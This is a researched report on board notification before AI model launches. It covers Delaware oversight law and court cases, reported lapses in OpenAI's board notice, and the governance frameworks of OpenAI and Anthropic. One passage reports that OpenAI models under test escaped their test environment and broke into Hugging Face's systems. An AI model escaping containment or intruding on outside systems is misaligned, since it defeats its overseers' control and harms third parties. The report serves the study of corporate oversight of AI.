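# Mandatory board notification before major AI model launches and deployments

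## What a board does, and what it means to notify one

A board notification rule requires a company's managers to tell its directors about certain events before they happen. At an AI developer, the event is usually the release of a new model. It can also be the discovery that a model is markedly more dangerous than earlier ones, or a deal to deploy a model at another company or a government. The rule may be in the company's bylaws, a board resolution, a published safety policy or a statute. Management still makes the decision, but the directors learn of it in time to affect it.

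Much of the interest in such rules stems from events at OpenAI, where a former director has said that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. OpenAI and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law determines what their directors may do and what information they may demand.

### How authority runs from directors to managers

Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a corporation's board either manages the business itself or directs the people who do. Almost every board of any size does the latter, appointing a chief executive and other officers who run the company on authority the board has delegated and can take back. H2O's *DGCL Sec. 141*, a teaching guide to the statute, explains that stockholders have no such power over management.

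Boards delegate broad authority to executives. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes the ordinary work of a venture-backed startup's board as hiring and firing senior managers, approving pay and budgets, and advising on long-term decisions such as a sale of the company. It does not list product launches. A chief executive who releases a model without telling the directors has usually acted within the delegated authority. Officers also owe duties to the company, and in 2023 the Delaware Court of Chancery held, in a case about McDonald's, that these include reporting serious warning signs upward. That general duty does not specify which events officers must report or by when.

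A board committee is a group of one or more directors to whom the board gives some of its powers. The Delaware Code lets a committee exercise nearly all of the board's authority over the business, except for changing the bylaws and acting on matters that the law reserves for a stockholder vote. A board could therefore give three of its members final authority over every model release. Only directors can sit on such a committee. The employee panels that review safety tests at AI companies are not board committees and work for management, however senior their members are. Fan and Nguyen want the law to require a board-level safety committee at every AI startup.

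Directors are part-time, and a software company could decide on a product and ship it between board meetings, even if its board met as often as Boeing's. Boeing's directors met at least every two months, and their safety committee met 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. In the meantime, outside directors rely on managers for information. Half of OpenAI's six directors in November 2023 worked at the company, and the others depended on them for news of it. When the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, that month, it said he had not been "consistently candid" with it and that this had hindered its work. Altman was also a director, so his case illustrates that one director's knowledge of a launch does not amount to notice to the board.

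Delaware law helps directors in two ways. Section 220 of the corporation statute lets any director examine the company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to the director's position. This is a strong right, but directors have to use it, and they won't request test results for a model they don't know about. Section 141(e) protects directors who rely in good faith on company records and on what officers and employees report to them. H2O's *DGCL § 141(e) Reliance* explains that directors cannot be expected to check every detail. A director who receives a notice with a summary of safety tests may therefore accept the summary without rerunning the tests. But this protection also gives directors little legal reason to question the summary, so a whole board can fail to challenge a careless notice.

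### Five levels of involvement

Suppose a company has built a model that can operate a user's computer unattended. Management wants to release it to the public on June 30. The board has nine members and next meets on July 20.

At the lowest level of notification, the directors learn about the model only after it launches, from the news that day or from the papers for the July meeting. This does not delay the launch. The board can still question the managers, order a fix, withdraw the model or replace the chief executive, but customers will have been using the product for up to three weeks.

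With notification, management sends every director a complete notice on June 16. Directors don't have to respond, and if none do, the model launches on June 30. Writing the notice takes staff perhaps a day or two, and it doesn't delay the launch if they draft it during testing. The rule gives the board two weeks to use its existing powers, without adding new ones. Directors who object can press for a special meeting, where a majority can order a halt, but a single director can only try to persuade the others.

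Consultation also requires management to keep the decision open until it has heard from the directors. The notice still goes out on June 16, but the directors question the managers on a call on June 22, and management decides on June 24. For about a week, the company cannot promise customers a firm date. Directors can ask why the team skipped a test or suggest starting with a smaller group of users. After hearing them, management may still launch as planned.

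If the rule requires approval, the company can't launch the model until the board votes to approve it. Under the default rules in the Delaware Code, five of the nine directors make a quorum, and three of those five can carry the motion. They may meet by telephone. They may also act without a meeting, but only if all nine consent in writing or electronically, so one unreachable director can be enough to force a call. A special meeting on June 25 would not delay the launch, but waiting for the regular meeting would delay it by twenty days. The directors also share responsibility for any launch they approve.

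If the board has a power to veto or delay, the default is again that the launch goes ahead. The model ships on June 30 unless the board, or a committee acting for it, steps in. In most cases this adds no delay, and when someone uses the power, the launch waits until the hold ends. The difference from approval shows in a tied vote. If eight directors attend and split evenly, the motion fails, so the model ships under a veto rule but not under an approval rule. A full board can stop its managers in any case, so the main use of a written veto is to name someone who can act quickly, such as a committee of three. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a power of this kind. Such a power is of little use without notification, because a committee that hears of the launch on July 1 is too late to delay it.

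### The stages at which a model comes into use

Companies usually deploy models in stages, rather than all on one day as in the example. The stages differ in who can use the model and in how much the company can undo.

| Stage | Who uses the model | What the company can still undo |
|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | Staff, and software agents working for the company | Nearly everything, unless the model has already acted on outside systems |
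| Limited test | A chosen group of outside testers or customers | Access, but not what the testers have learned or copied |
| Partner deployment | Another company or a government, and often that partner's own users | Access, within the terms of the contract |
| General release | Anyone who signs up or pays | Access, at the price of breaking products that customers have built on it |
| Release of weights | Anyone who downloads the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model | Almost nothing, because the copies stay in circulation |

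The order can vary. A partner may have a model months before the public does, and many models never reach the last stage. A company also cannot always keep a model at the stage it chose. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum.

The word "launch" is ambiguous in a notification rule because a model can be deployed in stages. Staff may have used the computer-operating model since April, and a dozen customers since May. A notice on June 16 would then be early for the general release but two months late for the internal deployment. A rule can require any level of board involvement at any stage. A board might reasonably want to be told about internal use, consulted on a partner deployment, and given a vote on a release of weights, which the board cannot later reverse.

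### What the courts require: Caremark, Marchand and Boeing

Delaware judges normally defer to directors' business decisions. Their main doctrine on what a board must make an effort to know comes from *Caremark*, a 1996 Court of Chancery decision. Caremark International, a health care company, had paid about $250 million to settle charges over payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Stockholders sued the directors for failing to notice. The directors had not known of any crime, and experts had told them that the company's contracts, though open to challenge, were lawful. Chancellor William Allen thought the claims weak and approved a settlement. He also wrote that directors must try in good faith to maintain a reporting system "adequate to assure the board that appropriate information will come to its attention" in good time (quoted by the lawyers Mentzel and Barney).

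Later decisions identified two ways directors can fail. They may never set up a reporting system, or they may set one up and then consciously ignore it. Either is a breach of the duty of loyalty, which puts directors' own money at risk, because a Delaware company can excuse its directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty. Because the charge is so serious, stockholders must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Even gross negligence is not enough. Courts decide most of these cases on the complaint alone, before any trial, so the "facts" in them are usually allegations.

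For two decades few such claims got past that point, but *Marchand v. Barnhill* did. In 2015 listeria in Blue Bell Creameries' ice cream killed three people, and the company had to recall all its products and nearly went bankrupt (Dechert, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Caremark Claim*, 2019). Repeated tests had found the bacteria, but the board's minutes showed no discussion of the results. The complaint alleged that the board had no food safety committee, set aside no regular time to discuss food safety, and had no rule requiring management to report on it (Foley & Lardner, *Delaware Supreme Court's Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*).

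The directors answered that Blue Bell had sanitation manuals and outside audits, that it complied with government rules, and that managers briefed the board on operations, according to Midpage's case summary, *Marchand II v. Barnhill*. The Court of Chancery agreed and dismissed the suit, reasoning that the stockholder was complaining about how well the systems worked. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It held that procedures inside the factories did not replace a system that reached the board, and that the complaint supported an inference that the directors had made no effort to build one. The ruling let the case proceed but did not find anyone liable. In February 2026 the Court of Chancery was preparing for a five-day trial, the first to test the limits of oversight claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability*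 (2026).

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. In *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed claims against the company's directors to proceed on similar grounds. According to the complaint, no committee was responsible for airplane safety, the board did not regularly discuss it, and managers reported on it when they saw fit, mostly with good news. The complaint also alleged that employees' worries about MCAS, the flight-control software involved in both crashes, never reached the directors. Zurn also found that the first crash was a red flag the board had ignored. The parties settled for $237.5 million, paid to the company, and Boeing agreed to create a safety committee of independent directors that would receive extensive reports.

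In January 2024, a panel known as a door plug blew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Workers had removed four bolts to make a repair, had not put them back and had kept no record of the removal. Stockholders sued again, and this time Zurn (2026) dismissed the case in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*. The board had discussed safety at every meeting. The stockholders spent ninety-five pages describing reports the directors had received and argued that nearly all of them were red flags. Zurn replied that accepting this argument would turn thorough reporting into evidence of disloyalty. Most of the reports concerned general risks that managers were already working on, or problems unrelated to the door plug.

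The reports that went to Boeing's board mentioned that regulators had opened investigations and taken formal action against the company. The stockholders said that some of these concerned missing removal records, the failure behind the missing bolts. The complaint did not show that the directors knew what the actions were about, so Zurn did not count them as a warning. Directors can therefore avoid liability when a report reaches them on time but omits the fact that mattered.

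Zurn also distinguished legal risk, where a company may be breaking the law, from business risk, which directors may weigh as they think best, and treated Boeing's production schedule as business risk. By the same reasoning, a hasty but lawful model release would probably count as business risk too, but a release that broke a safety statute would not. Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026) concludes that bad faith remains hard to plead even after a disaster.

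None of these cases concerned AI. We can fairly infer that model safety is as central to an AI developer as food safety was to Blue Bell, though food and aircraft companies have many more regulations they could violate. Even then, the cases require a good-faith system for reporting central risks to the board, not notice of each launch. The Supreme Court in *Marchand* left directors "great discretion" to design a system that suits their industry. An AI company whose safety committee received a serious report every quarter would very likely meet the standard, even if its directors learned of a particular release from the news. The closest thing to a notification rule in any of the cases is Boeing's own practice, which applies only after something has gone wrong. The board or its safety committee is meant to learn of a significant safety incident within 24 hours or as soon as reasonably practicable.

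## Reported cases of directors learning late

The best-known cases all come from OpenAI in the year or so before its board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. A nonprofit's board controlled the company at the time, and its directors answered to the mission of developing AI for the benefit of humanity, not to investors. In late 2022, three of the board's nine members ran OpenAI day to day: Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. When former directors say that "the board" did not know something, they presumably mean the other six.

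The main witnesses are two of those six: Helen Toner, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Both voted to dismiss Altman and left the board when he returned within days. Toner gave her first long interview about the dismissal to a podcast in May 2024. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, added details in her 2025 book *The Optimist*. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a further account in The New Yorker in April 2026, drawing on more than 100 interviews and on internal memos, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026).

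In May 2026 a jury in Oakland watched recorded depositions from both women in *Musk v. Altman*. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, had accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity to private profit. People take more care under oath than on a podcast, but both women had their own decision to defend, and Musk's side had called them. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, so it never had to choose between their accounts and Altman's.

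We know this much about OpenAI because its directors fired the chief executive and a co-founder went to court. Similar lapses would probably remain private at a company whose directors stayed on good terms with management, so these four cases are weak evidence of how common late notice is.

### ChatGPT, November 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Toner said in her podcast interview that the board had no warning: "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter." Hetzner (2024) reported the remark for Fortune in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. In her deposition, Toner added that she had seen screenshots of the product on Twitter. She was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. She had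 concluded that Altman was not motivated to help the directors oversee the company.

Shivon Zilis, a director from 2020 to 2023, testified in person on the same day. She said that the whole board had voiced "extreme concern" about such a large event happening without communication to directors, and that this was the first worry about Altman she raised inside OpenAI. Lopatto, Peters and Field (2026) report that directors discussed it at a board meeting. The timing is slightly unclear. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) seems to place the concern while OpenAI was still preparing the launch, which would mean that the directors knew about it. The Verge's reporters, who quote Zilis at greater length, took her to mean a release that had already happened, which fits Toner's account.

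Zilis is not a neutral witness. She works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him, and OpenAI's lawyer spent much of the cross-examination on differences between her deposition and her answers in court. But she had left the board before it fired Altman, and she sent him a message of support afterward. So a director who helped fire Altman and one who had no part in it agree under oath that the outside directors had no notice, which is about as good as evidence about a private meeting usually gets without the board's own minutes.

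Piedmont Exedra's trial report, *Musk v. Altman — Day 7*, links Toner's complaint that the board "did not know about it beforehand" to "ChatGPT-4", a product that never existed under that name. GPT-4 can't have been a complete surprise, because the directors had heard about its features in the winter before its public release in March 2023. The Daily Journal and The Verge both understood her to mean the original ChatGPT.

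OpenAI's defenders answer that nobody had much reason to tell the board. The Atlantic reported in 2023 that staff called ChatGPT a "low-key research preview". Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after Altman's return, made a similar argument in The Economist in 2024. They described ChatGPT as a research project and pointed out that GPT-3.5, the model behind it, had been available for more than eight months.

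This is a fair account of how the launch looked in advance. It explains why a manager might leave it off a board agenda without meaning to hide anything, and a rule that covered only new models would have missed ChatGPT too. But it doesn't contradict Toner or Zilis, and it leaves out what changed on November 30, when anyone could start talking to GPT-3.5 for free. Until then, people had used it mainly through a programming interface meant for developers. The forecast that few people would care was also management's own, and nobody asked the outside directors, who might well have shared it.

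The directors did learn of other matters in time. Zilis recalled the board considering a large energy purchase from Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman held stakes. The two men disclosed their interests and did not vote, and Zilis was able to say she disliked the deal. She and her colleagues also voted on Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. The company evidently had a way to bring large contracts and conflicts of interest to the board, but apparently had none for a free product with no contract attached.

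### The GPT-4 test in India

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, spent 2022 testing a chat feature for its Bing search engine under the code name Sydney. At some point that year, it gave users in India a version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, without telling them. According to Business Today's *Inside Sam Altman's OpenAI ouster* (2025), this was the first deployment of the model outside OpenAI's controlled environment. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint panel, the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), to review risky models before they reached users. Microsoft went ahead without the panel's clearance and, The New Yorker reported, against OpenAI's advice.

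McCauley heard about the test by chance, when someone mentioned it to her after a board meeting. Altman had attended the meeting but had not brought it up. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* cites Hagey's reporting for the same sequence. It does not name the director, but it adds that the person who told her was an employee. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

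It is harder to establish what Altman knew on the day of the meeting. Madhyamam also reports that OpenAI's leadership did not hear of the test at the time. If so, Altman may have learned of it late himself, and his reported silence at the meeting would matter much less. But if OpenAI advised against the test, someone there almost certainly knew of it beforehand. By the time the meeting ended, at least one employee knew that Microsoft had gone ahead, but the news had not reached the directors.

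Microsoft has changed its account of whether its tests in India involved GPT-4. In February 2023, after the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus drew attention to old complaints about Sydney, a spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020. Al-Sibai received much the same answer for *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago*. Another spokesperson, Frank Shaw, later told The New York Times that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4. Microsoft did not confirm that they had involved GPT-4 until after the New Yorker article appeared.

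The 2023 statement may have been true, though incomplete. If Sydney had run on older models for two years, Microsoft could switch it to a newer one without anything that looked like a launch. Anyone waiting for an announcement, including a director, could easily miss that change.

There were public warning signs. On November 23, 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, a user complained on a Microsoft forum that Sydney was "misbehaving". Another reported that the chatbot had called her "irrelevant and doomed". The support agent who replied did not seem to know what the posts were about. Mikhail Parakhin, a senior Microsoft executive, at first said there had been no negative feedback of this sort, then acknowledged that his team had missed some. The posts do not identify the model behind the replies, and Al-Sibai could not verify the transcripts. Still, if directors had known of the test that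 November, they could have asked for its results before Microsoft launched the new Bing in February.

Rosie Campbell, who studied the risks of advanced AI at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, told the jury she thought this model posed no great danger, but that OpenAI had to establish "strong precedents" for the more powerful ones to come, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Her claim about India is more believable because it is modest. Although Musk's lawyers had called her, she also conceded that OpenAI probably handled safety better than Musk's own company, xAI.

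The DSB is a joint panel of the two companies, and its approval process does not include notifying OpenAI's board. The directors would not have learned of this test from the DSB even if Microsoft had obtained clearance. Microsoft's failure to get clearance and the failure of OpenAI's managers to inform the directors were independent lapses.

### The GPT-4 features that had not all passed review

In the winter of 2022, as OpenAI prepared GPT-4 for public release, Altman told the directors that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to the model. Toner asked for the documents and found that the DSB had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a digest of an excerpt from Hagey's book, outlines the book's account of the episode.

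A director who relied on Altman's statement in good faith, as Delaware law allows, would have wrongly believed that two unapproved features had passed review. The statement appeared to be good notice because it came before the release and named the features and the body that had reviewed them.

Toner may have had this episode in mind when she said on the podcast in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes "on multiple occasions", which made it "basically impossible" for directors to know how well those processes worked. Fortune (2024) listed this among her most striking allegations, next to the one about ChatGPT, which got far more attention. The claim about safety processes seems more serious. Directors will at least read about an undisclosed launch in the news, as they did with ChatGPT, but they have no reason to keep asking about a feature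 once they have been told that a safety panel approved it.

Possible innocent explanations are that the panel approved some features subject to conditions, or that a subordinate gave Altman the wrong list. Hagey relied on insiders, and Toner, who is central to the story, later voted to dismiss Altman. But the claim is specific and should be the easiest of the four to check, since the DSB's files would show what the panel had approved and when.

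### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4 that could take in much longer documents, on November 6, 2023. OpenAI released it without a DSB review, and people who were there disagree about whether it needed one and what Altman said about this.

Hagey's version starts with a screenshot, apparently from the Slack messages of Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. In it, Altman indicated that OpenAI's legal team had said the model did not have to go to the DSB. The company's lead lawyer denied this, according to Windows Central. The screenshot was part of the material Sutskever and Murati had been gathering about Altman's conduct.

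The former directors described this somewhat differently in their depositions. Toner testified that Altman told the board GPT-4 Turbo did not need safety review. *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* reports McCauley's testimony that Altman had wrongly attributed that view to the legal department. The article also reports that she referred to the model's "launch in India", which looks like a confusion with Microsoft's test a year earlier.

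If Altman made the statement to the board, and the lawyer's denial is right, he gave the directors a false reason for skipping a safety check. If he made it only to Murati, he may have misled a colleague, but the directors learned of it from a file that another director was assembling against him.

The dispute over whether Altman misquoted the lawyers has tended to draw attention away from whether GPT-4 Turbo needed review at all. A manager could reasonably think that a cheaper version of a model already on sale needed no new review. Another could reply that a model able to read far longer documents is different enough to need its own testing. The lawyer's denial means that the legal team had not exempted GPT-4 Turbo, but it doesn't establish that the DSB had to review it. The panel's procedures were also still changing. Toner said they had become "less slapdash" during her time on the board,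 though she still worried about the panel's fragility when she gave her deposition.

Musk's lawyers hired David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, as an expert on nonprofits at $1,500 an hour. When they questioned him about the episode, they asked him to assume that Altman had released the model without review and had falsely told others that it needed none. According to Piedmont Exedra, Schizer said a board cannot accept that, even if the model turns out to be safe. Microsoft's lawyer objected that Schizer knew nothing about AI technology. Schizer replied that he did not need such knowledge to judge a nonprofit board's responsibilities, which seems right. But his opinion rested on assumed facts, so his testimony is not evidence that Altman did what the lawyers described.

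Testimony suggests that the GPT-4 Turbo announcement was not the cause of Altman's dismissal, although the board dismissed him eleven days later. Toner attributed the dismissal to a pattern of behavior rather than any one act. Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns over Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

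### What Altman and OpenAI say in reply

After Altman's return, OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate his dismissal. In March 2024 the company announced that the firm had found a breakdown in trust between Altman and the previous board. The firm concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him. It also found that concerns about product safety had not driven the decision.

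OpenAI's published summary did not go through the four cases. Zilis complained at the trial that the firm had not told the public what really happened. The review is useful evidence on whether the board had to fire Altman, but much weaker evidence on whether anyone warned the directors about ChatGPT, because a chief executive can fail to mention a launch without giving the board grounds for dismissal. "Breakdown in trust" is also a phrase that both sides could accept.

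Altman used much the same language in court. He refused to concede that the board had fired him for lying and blamed miscommunication and a loss of trust, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports. Musk's lawyer read him a list of former colleagues, including Toner and McCauley, who had testified that he lied to or misled them. Altman said he was not aware of their testimony but did not agree with it. He told the jury he felt bad about the "misunderstandings" with the board, according to Lopatto and Field (2026). He also said that when the directors dismissed him, they would not explain what they meant by a lack of candor.

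Murati's testimony supports parts of both accounts. She said Altman was at times deceptive with her and others, told people what they wanted to hear and set executives against one another. She also wanted him to stay as chief executive and thought the board had not followed a process anyone could trust.

Miscommunication could plausibly explain some of these cases. It explains ChatGPT well, since a busy company could easily fail to mention a product it did not expect to matter. It might explain GPT-4 Turbo, if Altman mistook a lawyer's passing remark for advice. It explains the three GPT-4 features less well, because Altman made a definite statement to the board about something he could have checked. Whether it explains the India case depends on when he found out. None of this proves an intention to deceive, but the outside directors were equally uninformed whether Altman was hiding things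 or forgetting them, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have been responsible for noticing that the directors had not been told.

### Sorting the cases by type of failure

The cases differ in where the information went wrong, and each has a different point still in dispute.

| Case | How notice failed | What remains in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | The outside directors received no notice | Whether the launch looked important enough to report |
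| GPT-4 in India | Some staff knew, but the news stopped below the board | When Altman learned of the test |
| GPT-4 features | The board received notice, and it was inaccurate | Why Altman's statement was wrong |
| GPT-4 Turbo | People disagreed about whether the review requirement covered the model | What the lawyers said, and whether Altman repeated it to the board |

Some cases fit more than one category. GPT-4 Turbo is also a case of inaccurate notice if Toner's version is correct and the lawyer's denial is true. India could be classed as a case of no notice, since no manager told the board anything, but it differs from ChatGPT in who made the decision. OpenAI's managers chose the ChatGPT launch date and could have emailed it to the directors. In the India case, Microsoft made the decision, so someone at OpenAI had to find out about it, see that it mattered, and then pass it upward.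 The employee who spoke to McCauley did all of this, but only in conversation and after the meeting had ended.

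## What company policies and laws now require

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, no large AI developer had a public policy on when to hold back a dangerous model. Anthropic published its first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft followed. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, these safety frameworks became a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

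The frameworks cover tests and safeguards in detail but contain little about directors. Only OpenAI has promised to bring major releases to a board committee. Anthropic's managers usually decide first and inform the board afterward. The other four companies leave release decisions to executives. None of the three laws requires a company to tell its directors about a launch in advance.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

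OpenAI has had two boards since it restructured in October 2025. One governs the nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and the other governs the public benefit corporation that builds the models, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The nonprofit appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them. The two boards have the same members except for Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, who sits only on the nonprofit's board and chairs its Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

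The Decoder reported that the four-member committee took on its present role in September 2024, when OpenAI announced that senior managers would brief it on evaluations for major model releases. OpenAI (2025) confirmed in an update on its voluntary commitments that the committee oversees major releases and can delay a release until OpenAI resolves any safety concerns.

This text is closer to a notification rule than anything the other five companies have published. But it does not specify which products count as "major" releases, how many days before launch management must give the briefing, or what happens if management skips it. It also covers only the committee's four members, so the other directors depend on what those four pass on.

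The committee gained outside backing when OpenAI restructured, because two attorneys general could object to the restructuring. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in the state. OpenAI signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) on October 27. Delaware issued a Statement of No Objection the next day. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists its conditions, which are largely the same as California's.

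Under both documents, the SSC can require safety measures, including halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The corporation's directors must also disregard stockholders' financial interests when deciding safety and security matters.

The two agreements also provide for a contract between the two OpenAI entities that would give the SSC a right to approve the corporation's safety and security actions. The California memorandum calls this an "effective approval right". Unlike a power to halt, such a right would require the corporation to get the committee's approval before a release. The memorandum contains both powers and describes the approval right as consistent with existing practice, which OpenAI had publicly described as a power to delay. The contract would presumably settle which applies, but OpenAI has not published it.

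Kolter described the committee's power more mildly, telling O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, that it could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met." He declined to say whether it had ever delayed a release, because its proceedings were confidential.

Six months later, testifying in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026, Kolter said that the committee had twice formally requested a delay, and that on many other occasions its questions before "final review" had delayed a model. He recalled no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and advocates who criticized the restructuring, quotes the transcript in a report that otherwise finds much fault with OpenAI's oversight. The testimony is good evidence that the committee hears about at least some releases early enough to affect them. The quoted testimony does not identify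 the models or give the length of the delays, so outsiders cannot judge whether the committee has ever stopped a release that management badly wanted.

The two agreements also give Kolter a right to information. He may attend every meeting of the corporation's board and its committees, and he receives whatever its directors regularly receive, plus anything else management sends them on safety. If management doesn't tell the directors about a launch, this right doesn't entitle Kolter to be told either.

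The California memorandum sets a strict notice rule for certain corporate changes, but not for model launches. The nonprofit must give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the corporation, a change to the corporation's mission, a material cut in the nonprofit's rights over it, or the relocation of either headquarters outside California. The notice must contain all material facts, and an incomplete one does not count as filed. A notice that arrives after 5 p.m. counts from the next business day. OpenAI has thus accepted a rule with defined events, a lead time and a test of completeness, and its lawyers could presumably draft a similar one for model launches.

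The committee may also lack the staff and time to act on what it is told. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit employs anyone to help it oversee the corporation, and the SSC's members are part-time directors. The campaign also asks what the committee knew before July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing its investigation, but not whether anyone had told the committee about earlier containment failures. A promise to brief directors on major releases would not have required OpenAI to report those failures, because the models were still being tested.

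### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, has detailed triggers, which the promise to brief the SSC lacks. It covers all of OpenAI's most advanced ("frontier") models that the company plans to deploy externally. It also covers AI agents that substantially extend what models can do, including significant agents that only staff use. A change to an existing model is covered if it means the earlier safety reports no longer apply, as releasing the weights or adding significant features might. A minor update is also covered if it turns out to be unexpectedly capable.

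For each covered model, staff test its abilities and send a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal panel whose members management appoints for one-year terms. If the model has reached a capability threshold, the SAG also judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. The SAG then makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee decides. Management can decide without the SAG, so the SAG cannot delay a release by withholding its advice.

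The SAG also decides whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear. Nobody seems to have had that job during the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo. Under the current rules, an employee who is unsure whether a cheaper version of an existing model needs review can ask the SAG.

None of these triggers requires anyone to send directors anything, including the Capabilities Report. The framework gives the SSC "visibility into processes" and allows it to review decisions and demand reports from management. The board can reverse a decision or order a different course. These are strong powers, but directors have to take the first step, as they do with their right to inspect company records.

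OpenAI is replacing this text. Constantin (2026) reported on August 18, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company thought the framework no longer fit the systems it was building. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated a model as Critical, the framework's highest level, for the first time. The nine items on OpenAI's *Safety* page from October 7 to November 9 do not include a new framework, so the April 2025 version was apparently still in force then. That version predates the restructuring, refers to a single board, and, as Not For Private Gain points out, omits the SSC's power to halt a release. If the new version required staff to send each Capabilities Report to the SSC when they send it to the SAG, OpenAI would have most of a notification rule.

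In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the EU. It requires managers to present material changes in the framework itself to the SSC and to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides OpenAI's models in the EU. The Irish board also oversees the most serious risks for the purposes of EU rules, but it cannot dismiss OpenAI's chief executive. The framework does not require anyone to tell either body about a particular release. For more detail on how OpenAI decides on deployments, it refers readers to the Preparedness Framework.

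### Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) oversee the company's managers. The LTBT's trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of its directors. They do not run the business, but they can replace directors who neglect the company's mission.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8. Its main product is the Risk Report, a published assessment of the dangers from Anthropic's models and whether the models' benefits justify those dangers. Staff draft the report and collect internal criticism of it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any resulting plans for development or deployment can go ahead. After approving the report, they must "promptly"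 send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT).

The feedback is valuable because it shows directors where the company's own experts disagreed with the conclusion. Toner had to request the documents on the three GPT-4 features, but under a rule like Anthropic's, directors would receive such documents with the decision.

The policy's requirements on timing are much weaker. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, on a schedule the policy separates from model releases. If a report comes out on March 1 and a new model on March 10, the next report may not be due until September 1, and nothing in the policy requires management to tell the board about the model before then. If the model is significantly more capable than those whose risks Anthropic has already analyzed publicly, the company must publish an analysis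 of it at launch. But the procedure for informing the board applies only to Risk Reports, so directors might first see that analysis when the public does.

Similar rules apply to internal deployment. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from the automation of research or from high-stakes misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers did not intend in a setting where that could be disastrous. In its next Risk Report, Anthropic must explain how management decided to deploy the model internally and whether the decision still looks reasonable. This gives directors an honest review, but they may receive it months after the model went into use.

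Anthropic's previous rules were stricter on this point. From October 2024 until the February 2026 rewrite, the company had to send any decision to deploy, along with the supporting report, to the board and the LTBT before moving forward. That requirement met this report's definition of notification, which the current policy does not meet for most releases. Anthropic may tell its directors more than the policy requires. Its chief executive sits on the board, but OpenAI's experience with Altman as a director shows that this does not guarantee the other directors are informed.

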